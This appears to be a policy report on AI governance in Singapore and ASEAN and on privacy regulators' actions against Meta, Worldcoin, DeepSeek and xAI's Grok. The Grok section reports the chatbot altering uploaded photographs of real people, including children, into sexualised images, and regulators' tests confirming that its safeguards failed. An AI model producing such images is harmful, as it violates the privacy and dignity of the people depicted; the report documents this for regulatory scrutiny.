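AI Verify has no pass mark, so a company can truthfully claim that it has tested a system with the kit whatever the results were. According to the ministry's launch announcement, *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), the kit defines no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias.

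### A fairness test with invented numbers

Suppose our lender wants to test its loan model for bias between two groups of customers, A and B. It runs the model on 1,000 past borrowers from each group as if they were new applicants. Their loans have ended, so the lender knows who repaid. The numbers here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 600 | |
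| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 400 | |
| Good borrowers the model would refuse | 80 of 800 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 10 points |
| Defaulters the model would approve | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | None |
| Refused applicants who had in fact repaid | 80 of 220 (36%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 6 points |

The first error rate, called the false positive rate, is worse for group B, where a person who would repay is twice as likely to be turned away as a similar person in group A. The second, the false negative rate, is the same for both groups. The third, the false discovery rate, is worse for group A, because a larger share of its refusals are mistakes. All three rates describe the same model and the same 2,000 people, and all are among the toolkit's eight measures.

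The lender cannot simply remove all the gaps. Suppose it improves the model so that it wrongly refuses only 60 of the 600 good borrowers in group B, or 10 per cent, the same as in group A, and still catches 280 of the 400 defaulters. It would then refuse 340 people in group B, and only 18 per cent of those refusals would be mistakes, against 36 per cent in group A. Closing the 10-point gap in the share of good borrowers refused would widen the 6-point gap in the share of refusals that are mistakes to about 19 points. While the two groups default at different rates, a model that makes mistakes cannot equalise every kind of error.

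If the lender had chosen the first measure, its report would show two bars, at 10 and 20 per cent, a gap of 0.1, and a note that the ideal gap is close to zero. If the lender considered the gap negligible, the report would recommend nothing further. Otherwise, it would suggest looking for bias in the data, reviewing the model's settings or correcting its outputs afterwards.

If the lender had chosen the second measure, the report would have shown two equal bars and no sign of the 10-point gap. Even with the first measure, the report would not establish whether 10 points is too many. The Model Framework describes a recruitment company, pymetrics, that uses a fixed threshold, the American "four-fifths rule", which requires the selection rate for any protected group to be at least 80 per cent of the majority's. The lender's model would narrowly fail this test, because it would approve 78 per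 cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, a ratio of 77 per cent. However, the rule covers hiring in the United States, and AI Verify does not apply it.

The test would also leave out anyone whom earlier staff or software refused a loan, including those refused unfairly, because the lender knows the outcome only for people who received loans. A test by gender would not reveal a gap by race unless the lender had also named race as a sensitive feature.

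### Who used it

Before the launch, ten companies tried AI Verify or commented on it, among them Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and two banks, DBS and Standard Chartered. The announcement does not separate those that ran the tests from those that only gave feedback. By April 2023, more than 50 companies had shown interest, according to the ministry, which named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as adopters of the older Model Framework. Neither figure counts finished reports, and companies need not publish theirs, so it is hard to judge how widely companies used the kit in these years.

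Singapore tried to widen that reach in June 2023. Teo (2023) announced in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* that the government would make AI Verify open source and set up an AI Verify Foundation to steer its development. The law firm Pinsent Masons had pointed out at the toolkit's launch that nobody outside the pilot could fully assess it. Outsiders could now inspect the code, and the licence also lets anyone adapt it or build it into a commercial product. The foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, and its early members included IBM, Google, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. The government argued that testing methods were too immature for it to develop them alone. Relying on these members gives companies that sell AI a say in how people test it.

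That October, IMDA and the American standards agency NIST finished matching AI Verify to NIST's framework, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023).

### Objections and Singapore's replies

The most obvious weakness is that companies test themselves, choosing which model to test, which data to use and which questions do not apply to them. The toolkit offers some protection against tampering, since only an unmodified report generated by the software counts as an AI Verify report, but it cannot check whether the test data were representative.

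Officials defended self-testing on practical grounds. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article from the time of the launch, explains that companies keep their models and data in-house. It calls voluntary self-assessment "a start", to be followed by independent testers and then by bodies that certify the testers' results. This plan has been partly carried out, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a programme to accredit testing firms, though companies still decide whether to hire one.

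The freedom to choose measures and limits is a deeper problem, as the loan example shows. In 2021 and 2022, Singapore said that agreed limits did not yet exist and that companies using the kit would provide the experience needed to set them, industry by industry. This work has made little progress. The current version, set out in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, consists of principles, outcomes, processes and evidence, and no longer includes thresholds.

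AI Verify's updated checklist also drops at least one numerical limit. The 2023 version had a statistical test for whether a model gives consistent answers, with the acceptable range set at 1.96 standard deviations. The updated version requires only that the results fall within limits the system's owner accepts. This is probably because the 2025 revision extended the checklist to generative AI, whose answers naturally vary.

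Singapore can reasonably argue that legislation would not have produced the missing limits either, because the EU passed its AI Act and still had to wait for the technical standards.

The last objection is that companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework or the test kit. The firms most likely to volunteer for a fairness test are presumably those that already take fairness seriously. Singapore relies instead on commercial pressure, expecting customers, investors and business partners to favour companies that can show their results. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the success of this approach would depend on whether the kit was cheap, whether companies saw value in it and whether it helped them comply with foreign rules such as the EU's.

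The PDPC also warns that following the Model Framework does not excuse a company from any legal duty, though it may help the company show that it handled data responsibly. In her June 2023 speech, Teo compared AI safeguards to brakes, speed limits and seatbelts, which give road users confidence. The comparison fits a voluntary scheme poorly, because speed limits are mandatory.

Singapore does have binding rules in related fields. The ministry said in its April 2023 answer that the country already regulates data use, cybersecurity, misinformation and online harms. Its approach to AI itself has hardly changed. DPEX Network's *Singapore's rules on AI will neither be too tight* reported that in April 2026 the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, was still promising rules neither too tight nor so loose that companies "run wild". *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins,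 reviews the three AI documents that Singapore issued that May and June, which were a voluntary framework, a discussion paper and a set of draft advisory guidelines.

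## 2023 to early 2024: ASEAN agrees a voluntary regional guide

ASEAN ministers agreed in February 2023 that the region needed an "AI guide", according to Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023). ASEAN's digital plan to 2025 had already called for regional advice on AI ethics, and ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier. In early 2024 ASEAN adopted a voluntary guide that takes most of its method from Singapore's 2020 framework.

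### The EU's campaign and the draft

While ASEAN officials worked on the guide, the EU was trying to persuade Asian governments to pass binding rules modelled on its draft AI Act, such as a requirement that technology firms disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. The EU and its member states had sent officials to talks with at least ten countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, according to Reuters' *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, published in July 2023. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, hoped to see the European rules "copied, applicable and mirrored", as had happened with the GDPR. Seven people close to the talks described a lukewarm response. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines feared that hasty regulation would stifle innovation.

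The EU had less to offer than it did with the GDPR, because copying the AI Act does not give countries easier access to European data. It was also asking governments to copy a law that it had not yet passed and that 160 business executives had just criticised as a threat to Europe's competitiveness.

By October 2023 ASEAN was circulating a confidential draft of its guide to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that the draft had no category of unacceptable risk and so banned nothing. An IBM executive, Stephen Braim, welcomed how closely it matched the voluntary framework of the American standards agency NIST. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries thought the EU had rushed to regulate before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. A European Commission spokesperson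 now said that the EU wanted "similar principles" and was not seeking full harmonisation.

Besides companies, the drafters consulted all the member states and ASEAN's partner governments, according to *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024), a study from the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Neither Reuters nor Fong mentions any consultation of consumer groups or trade unions.

The digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* at their meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. In their joint statement, ASEAN (2024) also welcomed a recommendation to set up a working group on AI governance, whose initial topics would include generative AI. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who chaired the meeting, presented the guide as a way to tell AI developers and foreign policymakers to keep the region's "needs and expectations in mind", and said a common text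 would make those needs easier to meet (Teo (2024), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*).

The guide draws on the EU's voluntary 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and on a UNESCO recommendation. It does not include the two disclosure rules that European officials had lobbied for, but its chapter on future work lists copyright infringement as a risk of generative AI and suggests digital watermarks as one way to label AI-generated content.

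### Seven principles and four components

ASEAN describes the guide as practical advice for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI. It opens with seven principles:

| Principle | What it asks for | An example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI is in use and how it reaches decisions | Show doctors which factors raised a patient's predicted risk of cardiac arrest |
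| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct it | Include students of different genders and ethnicities in data for education software |
| Security and safety | Assess risks and protect systems from attack | Let a driver easily take back control of a self-driving car |
| Human-centricity | Benefit people and do not manipulate them | Avoid default settings that share a user's data against their interests |
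| Privacy and data governance | Follow data protection law and control who has access to data | Add small changes to raw data so that nobody can identify individuals |
| Accountability and integrity | Make people answerable for what AI systems decide | Document and correct errors |
| Robustness and reliability | Make systems cope with unexpected inputs | Test in a range of conditions before release |

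The guide turns these principles into practices under four components. Under the first, internal governance, a company might set up an ethics board with members from law, philosophy and technology, and require more senior approval for riskier projects. ASEAN accepts that such a board may be too much for a small company. The second component, the level of human involvement, is the core of the risk method.

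Operations management, the third component, follows a system through five stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use. The guide advises developers not to let gender or ethnicity drive a model's decisions where they can reasonably avoid it, but to keep such data for testing whether the results are biased. Removing the data too early can hide the bias.

The last component, communication, covers what a company tells customers and staff. Like Singapore, ASEAN considers it reasonable to offer a human review of fully automated decisions that may significantly affect someone. Much of the advice is for companies that buy their AI, as most in the region presumably do. They can use the contract to require the developer to supply information on its data, model and safeguards. If the product is off the shelf or open source and this information is not available, they should consider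 how much that matters before using it.

### How much human control

As in Singapore's framework, a company decides whether to keep a human in, over or out of the loop based on how severe and how likely the harm could be. ASEAN added three risk levels that link this assessment to the degree of human control. Minimal-risk systems may run with little human intervention. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. High-risk systems need close human control so that they cannot make dangerous decisions on their own.

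The guide defines a system as minimal risk if both the severity and the probability of harm are low, and as high risk if the severity "and/or" the probability is high. If each is rated only low or high, no system can be medium risk. Read literally, the definitions would also make a shopping site's recommendation software high risk if it often suggested the wrong product, although the guide uses recommendation software as its example of a system that needs no human in the loop. Companies have to use their own judgement, and two companies with the same software could reach different answers.

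The guide is better on what can go wrong once a person is in the loop. It warns of "rubber stamping", where someone gets so used to an accurate system that they approve its output without looking and miss its occasional mistakes. It also advises companies to consider whether the system's output is the only input to the person's decision or one of a dozen. Data protection law has faced the same problem, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions still apply when human sign-off is only a token step.

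### A hospital fills in the form

Annex A of the guide is a risk assessment template with 39 questions in five groups. Each question has suggestions beside it and a space for the answer. Suppose an Indonesian hospital wants to buy software that uses nurses' notes and vital signs to rank emergency patients by urgency. A foreign company developed the software, mainly on records from its own country. The hospital and the numbers in this example are invented.

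The first four questions cover the purpose. The hospital writes that it wants to shorten waits for the sickest patients, and it must state whether the expected benefits outweigh the costs. The next four cover who is in charge. The hospital puts the medical director at the head of a small committee and plans training for the nurses.

The third group contains the risk assessment. The worst harm is that the software ranks someone with a heart attack as non-urgent, which could kill them, so the severity is high. The probability is harder to judge. If the hospital sees 30,000 emergency patients a year, 3,000 of them need immediate care, and the software underrates 2 per cent of those 3,000, it underrates 60 patients a year, or 0.2 per cent of everyone who comes in. The template has no cut-off, so the hospital could defend calling this either low or high. The choice makes no difference here because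 the high severity alone calls for close human control. The hospital answers "human in the loop", meaning the software will suggest a ranking and a nurse will decide.

How much this helps depends on the nurses. If they are busy and used to the software being right, they may catch only 20 of the 60 mistakes, leaving 40 patients still waiting too long. The answer on the form would be the same if they caught all 60. For another question, about how the hospital will keep identifying risks after deployment, the template suggests setting performance indicators. A careful hospital would count the cases that both the software and the nurse got wrong. The template also suggests having the software flag cases where its output is uncertain.

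The foreign records become a problem in the fourth group, which has 23 questions, mostly on data and testing. These include whether the records are representative of the patients the software will meet, whether anyone has tested it on different demographic groups, and whether it can handle an unexpected input, such as a mistyped blood pressure. The hospital cannot answer these without the developer's help. If the developer refuses, the hospital can run its own trial on past cases, buy different software or leave the answer blank. For three questions in this group, including whether the data are up to date and relevant, the column of suggestions contains only "N.A.".

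The last four questions are about communication. The hospital puts up a sign saying that it uses AI in triage and gives a phone number for complaints. It must also decide whether patients can opt out, though someone who arrives unconscious can't make that choice.

When the hospital finishes the form, it has a useful record of its reasoning, and it may have learned that it knows too little about the product. It gets no score and has nobody to send the form to. It could answer "no" to the question about demographic testing and start using the software the next day, unless the country's health or privacy law prevented it.

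### What came from Singapore

The template is an adaptation of the self-assessment guide that accompanied Singapore's framework, as the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* notes. Much of the rest is Singaporean too:

| | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Two | Seven |
| Main areas of advice | Four | The same four, with the same titles |
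| Human involvement | Three levels, and a grid of severity and probability | The same, plus three risk levels |
| Intended readers | Companies that deploy AI at scale | Developers and deployers, with chapters for governments |
| Effects on employment | Left to other forums | Companies should assess them and redesign jobs |
| Cyberattacks | Leaves out catastrophic failure after an attack | Covers attacks on AI systems and recovery from them |
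| Generative AI | No specific advice | A list of risks, for future work |

Some passages are nearly identical. Both documents mention high-speed trading and driverless cars as cases where a human in the loop is impractical, and both suggest telling a rejected borrower that they would have been approved with 15 per cent less debt. Reuters had singled out the guide's advice to respect cultural differences as a contrast with the EU's approach, but the PDPC had already advised companies operating in several countries to consider local norms, using gaming advertisements as its example.

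Singapore hosted the meeting that endorsed the guide and already had a tested text, so it is not surprising that ASEAN built on that text. As a result, countries with very different economies adopted a method written for Singapore's companies. ASEAN's main additions were the risk levels and the two chapters for governments.

### Advice to governments

The chapter on national policy recommends that governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, encourage companies to use governance tools such as AI Verify, and teach citizens about AI's risks and benefits. It does not recommend passing an AI law or creating a regulator. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins attributes this emphasis on skills and research to a fear that strict rules would reduce business opportunities.

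The guide makes three regional recommendations. The first is the working group, with representatives from each member state. The second is to adapt the guide to generative AI. The guide lists risks including convincing mistakes, deepfakes, leaks of memorised training data and biased output, and suggests a framework for dividing responsibility between the companies involved. ASEAN published a supplement on generative AI in 2025. The third is a collection of case studies of organisations that follow the guide, which ASEAN hoped would inspire others.

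### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning software that mainly recommends, filters or predicts. This excludes ChatGPT, the AI product that most people in the region had heard of, which had been out for fourteen months when ministers endorsed the guide. The guide does not keep to this scope consistently, since one of its six case studies describes how Singapore's government approves its own products built on large language models.

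The guide is also limited to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". The wording is ambiguous, but it probably excludes both military systems and dual-use ones, which have civilian and military uses. A general-purpose model that can find software flaws might well count as dual-use. If so, the guide would not apply to the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, even if it covered generative AI. Police and border surveillance also seem to be excluded, because they are not commercial.

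ASEAN states that organisations apply the guide voluntarily and that it does not change anyone's legal rights or duties. It therefore contains no penalties or complaints procedure and does not require companies to report whether they follow it.

### Should the rules have been voluntary?

The case for voluntary rules rests on the differences between ASEAN's members. According to The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024), the guide is meant to be flexible because members are at "different stages of digital development", though ASEAN hopes to establish common principles eventually. Fong cites the World Bank's 2021 percentile rankings for the rule of law, in which ASEAN's high-income members averaged 89 and its upper-middle-income members 57.5, while Cambodia stood at 19.2 and Myanmar at 5.8. A detailed AI law would have little effect in a country whose courts and regulators could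 not apply it. Fong concludes that with no central legislature and such different capacities, anything more ambitious than a light-touch guide would not have suited the region.

Supporters also argue that voluntary rules are good for business. Technology executives told Reuters that a hands-off approach limits compliance costs in a region where local laws are already complicated. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) argues that the voluntary approach gives companies more freedom to experiment, which could help the region's innovation in the long term. This is plausible but was hard to test in early 2024. The EU's Act had not yet become law, and China, which already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, differed from Southeast Asia in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Investors also consider other factors,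 such as wages, power supply and market size, so the effect of AI rules alone would be hard to isolate.

Critics argue that a voluntary guide does nothing for people harmed by AI. During the drafting, *AI rules needed in ASEAN, experts say* (Sarmiento, 2023) reported experts' calls for regulation that reflected the diverse experiences of people in the region. Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, observed that ASEAN governments saw AI through a "pragmatic, utilitarian lens", as a way to boost the economy and improve public services.

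Fong, who supports the light-touch approach, makes a related criticism. The guide deals almost entirely with prevention, while criminals already use AI for fraud and disinformation, and victims need a way to seek redress. Fong suggests updating copyright and e-commerce laws, which is faster than writing new statutes, and strengthening the agencies that enforce them. But some members lack even these basic laws, and their legal institutions are the weakest. Redress would therefore come first to people in the richer countries, who already have the most protection.

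Following the voluntary guide also costs money, because companies need technical, risk and compliance staff. Fong cites research showing that compliance costs the smallest firms the most per employee, and an estimate that the Asia-Pacific region was short of 2.7 million cybersecurity professionals in 2023. Large companies can absorb the cost and advertise their good conduct, so the guide could widen their lead over small ones. Fong suggests grants and tax breaks for small firms, and sorting AI systems by risk, as Thailand proposed and the EU did, so that companies could introduce the safeguards in stages.

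The argument about unequal members is convincing for ASEAN as a whole, which could hardly have agreed on a binding AI treaty in a year, or enforced one. It is a much weaker reason for each government to keep its own rules voluntary. Singapore has the institutions to enforce an AI law and chose not to pass one, while Vietnam, which scored 48.6 on the same rule-of-law measure, passed one in 2025. The guide leaves members free to legislate, and ASEAN encourages national authorities to refer to it when they write their own policies, but the guide's recommendations offer very little help with legislation.

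### Who has used it

There is little evidence that companies changed anything because of the guide. Its six case studies describe what organisations were doing before ASEAN adopted it, so they cannot show its effect. Three come from Singapore: two government bodies and UCARE.AI, a start-up whose software predicts hospital bills. UCARE.AI had aligned its practices with Singapore's own framework. The others are the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek, the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz and the accounting firm EY, which describes its existing principles as aligned with ASEAN's. Companies do not have to register or report, so the guide produces no count of its users.

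Surveys from the time suggest that companies' readiness for AI had little to do with their government's. Fong cites a 2023 survey by the technology company Cisco of firms with at least 500 employees, in which 71 per cent of Indonesian firms rated themselves fully or moderately prepared for AI, compared with 48 per cent in Singapore. Singapore's government scored highest in the region on a separate index. Because the firms rated themselves, the gap may only mean that Singaporean managers had a clearer idea of what preparation involves.

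Ministries' activity is somewhat better documented, though mostly for work within ASEAN. In June 2024 the bloc's science ministers took note of a discussion paper on generative AI that was to "complement and enhance" the guide, according to ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024). A month later, in a bulletin for businesses, ASEAN (2024) counted six members with national AI policies: Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines.

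Most of these were general AI strategies. Fong found specific policies on AI governance in only four countries. Indonesia's was voluntary and for businesses, Singapore's covered organisations more broadly, Malaysia's also addressed users, and Thailand was attempting mandatory standards. Brunei and Laos had neither a strategy nor a governance policy. Fong judged that implementing the national guidelines, let alone enforcing them, remained a key challenge.

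## 2023 to 2026: privacy regulators act against AI companies

While ASEAN was adopting unenforceable advice, several of its members already had binding data protection laws, as did Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. In 2023, regulators began applying those laws to AI companies. Some published guidance on training models with personal data. Others ordered companies to stop such training, stop scanning people's eyes or change an app.

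### Two answers on training data

A company that wants to train a model often already holds the customer data it needs. In Singapore, it often does not have to ask those customers for consent again, because the country's data protection act allows exceptions to its consent rule. The *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision* (2024), issued by the regulator, the PDPC, explain how two of these exceptions apply to AI.

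Under the business improvement exception, a company may reuse personal data that it collected lawfully to improve or develop products, run its operations better, learn what customers prefer or personalise what it offers them. The exception applies only if the company cannot reasonably achieve the purpose without data that identifies individuals, and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. The PDPC's examples include a social network's recommendation engine, software that assigns jobs to platform workers, and a system that does the initial screening of job applicants. Companies may also use the exception to test a model for bias, which can require data on race or religion.

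The research exception covers commercial research with no product planned. The research must require identifiable data and have a clear public benefit, and the company may not use the results to make any decision that affects the people the data describes. Unrelated companies can share data for joint research under this exception if asking for consent is impracticable.

Our online lender, which wanted to fine-tune a model on ten years of loan files, could probably rely on the business improvement exception, since better lending decisions improve an existing service. The PDPC encourages companies to anonymise data first but accepts that doing so can make a model less accurate. A company that keeps the names in should record its reasons and have a suitably senior manager make the decision. Its borrowers might never find out, because companies do not strictly have to disclose that they relied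 on this exception, though the PDPC encourages them to describe their safeguards in their published policies.

The guidelines do not bind anyone, including the PDPC. They also do not cover generative AI, as the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2024) points out. A developer that copies the web to train a language model would more likely rely on another part of Singapore's act, which lets organisations use publicly available personal data without consent.

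The Philippine regulator is stricter about public data. The National Privacy Commission's *Guidelines on the Application of Republic Act No. 10173*, issued in December 2024, state that personal data remain legally protected after someone makes them public. A company must choose a legal basis before it trains or tests a model on such data. By default, it must also leave out any personal data unlikely to improve the system.

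This would make the loan files harder for the lender to use. Such files often contain tax returns and social security numbers, which the Philippine act classes as sensitive, and legitimate interest is not a legal basis for using sensitive data. The lender would probably have to ask its borrowers for consent.

The commission also says companies must let people object to the use of their data, correct it or erase it before, during and after training. If a request is not feasible, the company must explain why and come as close as it can to the same result by other means, such as filtering what the model says about the person. A company that has not built a way to handle such requests cannot argue that they are unreasonable.

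When an automated decision poses a significant risk to someone's rights, the commission requires human intervention by people with the competence and authority to change the outcome. This addresses rubber-stamping better than the statutes do. The commission also prohibits "AI washing", in which a company overstates the role of AI to its customers' detriment. The document is an advisory, but it interprets a binding act, so a company that ignores it risks an order under that act.

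### Brazil suspends Meta's training

In the spring of 2024 Meta told Brazilians that it could use their public posts, photos and captions to train generative AI. The new policy took effect on 26 June. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an inspection on its own initiative and on 2 July ordered Meta to suspend the training. According to The Express Tribune's *Brazil orders Meta to stop using user data to train AI* (2024), the penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $8,800) a day.

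The authority had four objections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out:

- Meta relied on legitimate interest, which Brazilian law does not accept as a basis for using sensitive data. Photos and posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sex life. Even for ordinary data, Meta had to respect what users could legitimately expect, and people who had shared pictures with friends years earlier could not have expected this.
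- Meta had not told Brazilians properly. Europeans got emails and app notifications, while Brazilians had to find the change in Meta's online privacy centre.
- Opting out took eight steps.
- Meta had not shown how training on children's data served the children's best interests, a test that Brazilian law sets for any use of such data.

Meta called the order a setback and asked the ANPD to withdraw it. The board refused on 10 July because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence, but it gave the company five more working days to present a plan. Meanwhile, Meta switched off generative AI features already available in Brazil (Notebookcheck, 2024). It is unclear whether the order required this or Meta wanted to show Brazilians what they were losing because of the dispute.

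The ANPD lifted the general suspension on 30 August. Under the plan it approved, Meta would notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training began, and offer a simpler opt-out form that people without a Meta account could also use. It would also replace names and other identifiers in the data before training. Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). The ban on using the data of anyone under 18 stayed in place.

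The authority got real improvements in two months, but it left the main legal question, whether legitimate interest can justify AI training at all, to the continuing inspection. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that nobody had established whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before the order, or what would happen to that data if it had. Users gained a right to refuse, but Meta does not have to ask them first, and most people never change a default.

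### Worldcoin and the price of an iris

Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs a project called Worldcoin, renamed World in 2024. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software turns the image into a numerical code used to check whether that person has registered before. The company argues that people will need a way to prove they are human as AI fills the internet with convincing fakes. In many countries it paid new users in cryptocurrency to register, and these payments became the main legal problem.

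| Country | Who acted | Law | Main objection | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | High Court, May 2025 | Data protection | No adequate impact assessment; payment undermined consent | Delete the biometric data within seven days |
| Brazil | ANPD, January 2025 | Data protection | Payment undermined consent to the use of sensitive data | Stop paying for scans |
| Indonesia | Communications ministry, May 2025 | Registration of online services | One local company was unregistered and the service used another's registration | Suspension of the registration |
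| Philippines | National Privacy Commission, October 2025 | Data protection | Payment made consent invalid; poor transparency; excessive collection | Stop processing |

Kenya's data commissioner had tried to act much earlier, telling Tools for Humanity to stop its scans in May 2023, but the company carried on. After the official launch that July, crowds queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). The interior ministry, which can call on the police, halted the scans on 2 August. The court ruling came almost two years later, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. The court based its ruling on the data protection act, but the data commissioner, who is in charge of the act, had not been able to stop the company alone.

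Regulators in Kenya, Brazil and the Philippines reasoned in nearly the same way. Consent must be free, and offering cash to someone who badly needs it may leave them with little real choice. However, people often accept money for risky or unpleasant things, and an adult in São Paulo may reasonably prefer the tokens to an abstract privacy interest. The regulators' position is more convincing for biometric data than for a shopping survey, because people can change a leaked password but not their irises. The ANPD also considered how difficult it was to have the data deleted or to withdraw consent.

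Tools for Humanity mostly stopped when regulators ordered it to. In Brazil it appealed and lost, and in March 2025 the ANPD set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it resumed payments. It paused its scans in Indonesia, where it had collected codes from more than 500,000 people. The Indonesian ministry acted quickly because it only had to establish a registration fault, not decide whether buying consent is legal.

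### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model matched much more expensive American ones on many tests. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission asked the company how its chatbot app handled data. DeepSeek appointed a representative in South Korea and admitted it had not considered Korean law enough. On the commission's advice, it withdrew the app from Korean app stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

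The commission announced its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning it in its privacy policy. It had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface, but the commission saw no need to send prompts for that. DeepSeek had also given users no way to keep their prompts out of training.

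The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts destroyed and establish a proper legal basis for its transfers abroad. By then the company had stopped sending the prompts, added an opt-out from training and published a privacy policy in Korean. The app returned to the app stores on 28 April.

This case was quicker and more cooperative than the others, and it produced specific changes to the product. But the commission dealt only with the app. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so anyone in South Korea could download and run the same model throughout the suspension. Doing so sent no data to China and gave the commission no reason for concern.

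### Grok: two blocks and a privacy case

At the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X used its chatbot Grok, developed by his AI company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. The Philippines also blocked it for a time, according to LexisNexis' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Elon Musk's Grok chatbot*.

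Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia relied on its data protection law. The Indonesian official in charge, Alexander Sabar, described the harm as a violation of privacy and of people's right to their own image, as VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X* reported. But the ministry acted under a 2020 regulation on private companies that run online services, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content*. The regulation requires operators to keep prohibited content off their systems and allows the ministry to cut off those that do not. It was ready to use, while Indonesia's data protection law still lacked much of what it needed for enforcement.

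Malaysia used its communications law. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, citing laws including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which prohibits obscene and grossly offensive content online. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. SoyaCincau (2026) reported the commission's view that this did not address risks arising from the AI tool's design.

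Both governments restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, after X confirmed at a meeting that it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, after X sent the ministry a letter listing its measures. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* quotes Sabar describing the restoration as conditional and open to review at any time.

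Brazil applied data protection law to the same product. From 9 to 16 January, staff at the ANPD (2026) tested the free versions of Grok on photographs of a colleague. When they asked for nude images of a named person without uploading a photo, Grok produced blurred pictures, blocked the download and would not remove the blur. When they uploaded a real photograph, it changed the person's clothes and placed the person in a sexualised setting.

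The agency's legal reasoning went further than in the Meta case. It held that an AI-generated image of an identifiable person is personal data even though the scene never happened, so generating the image is a use of personal data that needs a legal basis. X had none for these images, because people had not posted their photographs to have them turned into pornography. The protection also covers people who have never used X. The agency rejected the idea that only the user who typed the request was responsible, because X had deliberately built Grok into its network.

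In a separate ANPD inquiry into Grok's training data, X had described safeguards against inappropriate answers and rated the overall risk as minimal. Those safeguards covered only text, because Grok could not yet generate video or audio when the agency asked. The assessment did not help X because the product had since changed.

On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer office jointly asked X to stop generating such images, set up procedures within 30 days to find and remove existing ones, and write an impact assessment specific to Grok's synthetic content, according to Moraes's *The Grok case in Brazil*. X reported that it had acted, but on 11 February the three bodies rejected its answer because X had supplied no evidence that its measures worked and preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing the images. The ANPD and the consumer office ordered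 X to add safeguards to every version of Grok immediately and provide proof within five working days or risk fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The prosecutors demanded monthly reports.

The blocks were faster and put more immediate pressure on X, but they also cut off people with harmless uses, and anyone with a virtual private network could get around them. Governments lifted them largely on the basis of X's own assurances. Malaysia accepted X's confirmation 19 days before Brazil's authorities found that the problem persisted. Malaysian users may have had better safeguards than Brazilians by then, but no one has published a test confirming this.

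### What the companies changed

Most of the changes were local. Meta gave Brazilians roughly the notices that Europeans already had, but it carried on as before in the United States, where Fortune (2024) noted that there was no national online privacy law and such training was already under way. It is hard to call this a worldwide effect, but it suggests that companies give in more easily when they have already built the required feature for another market.

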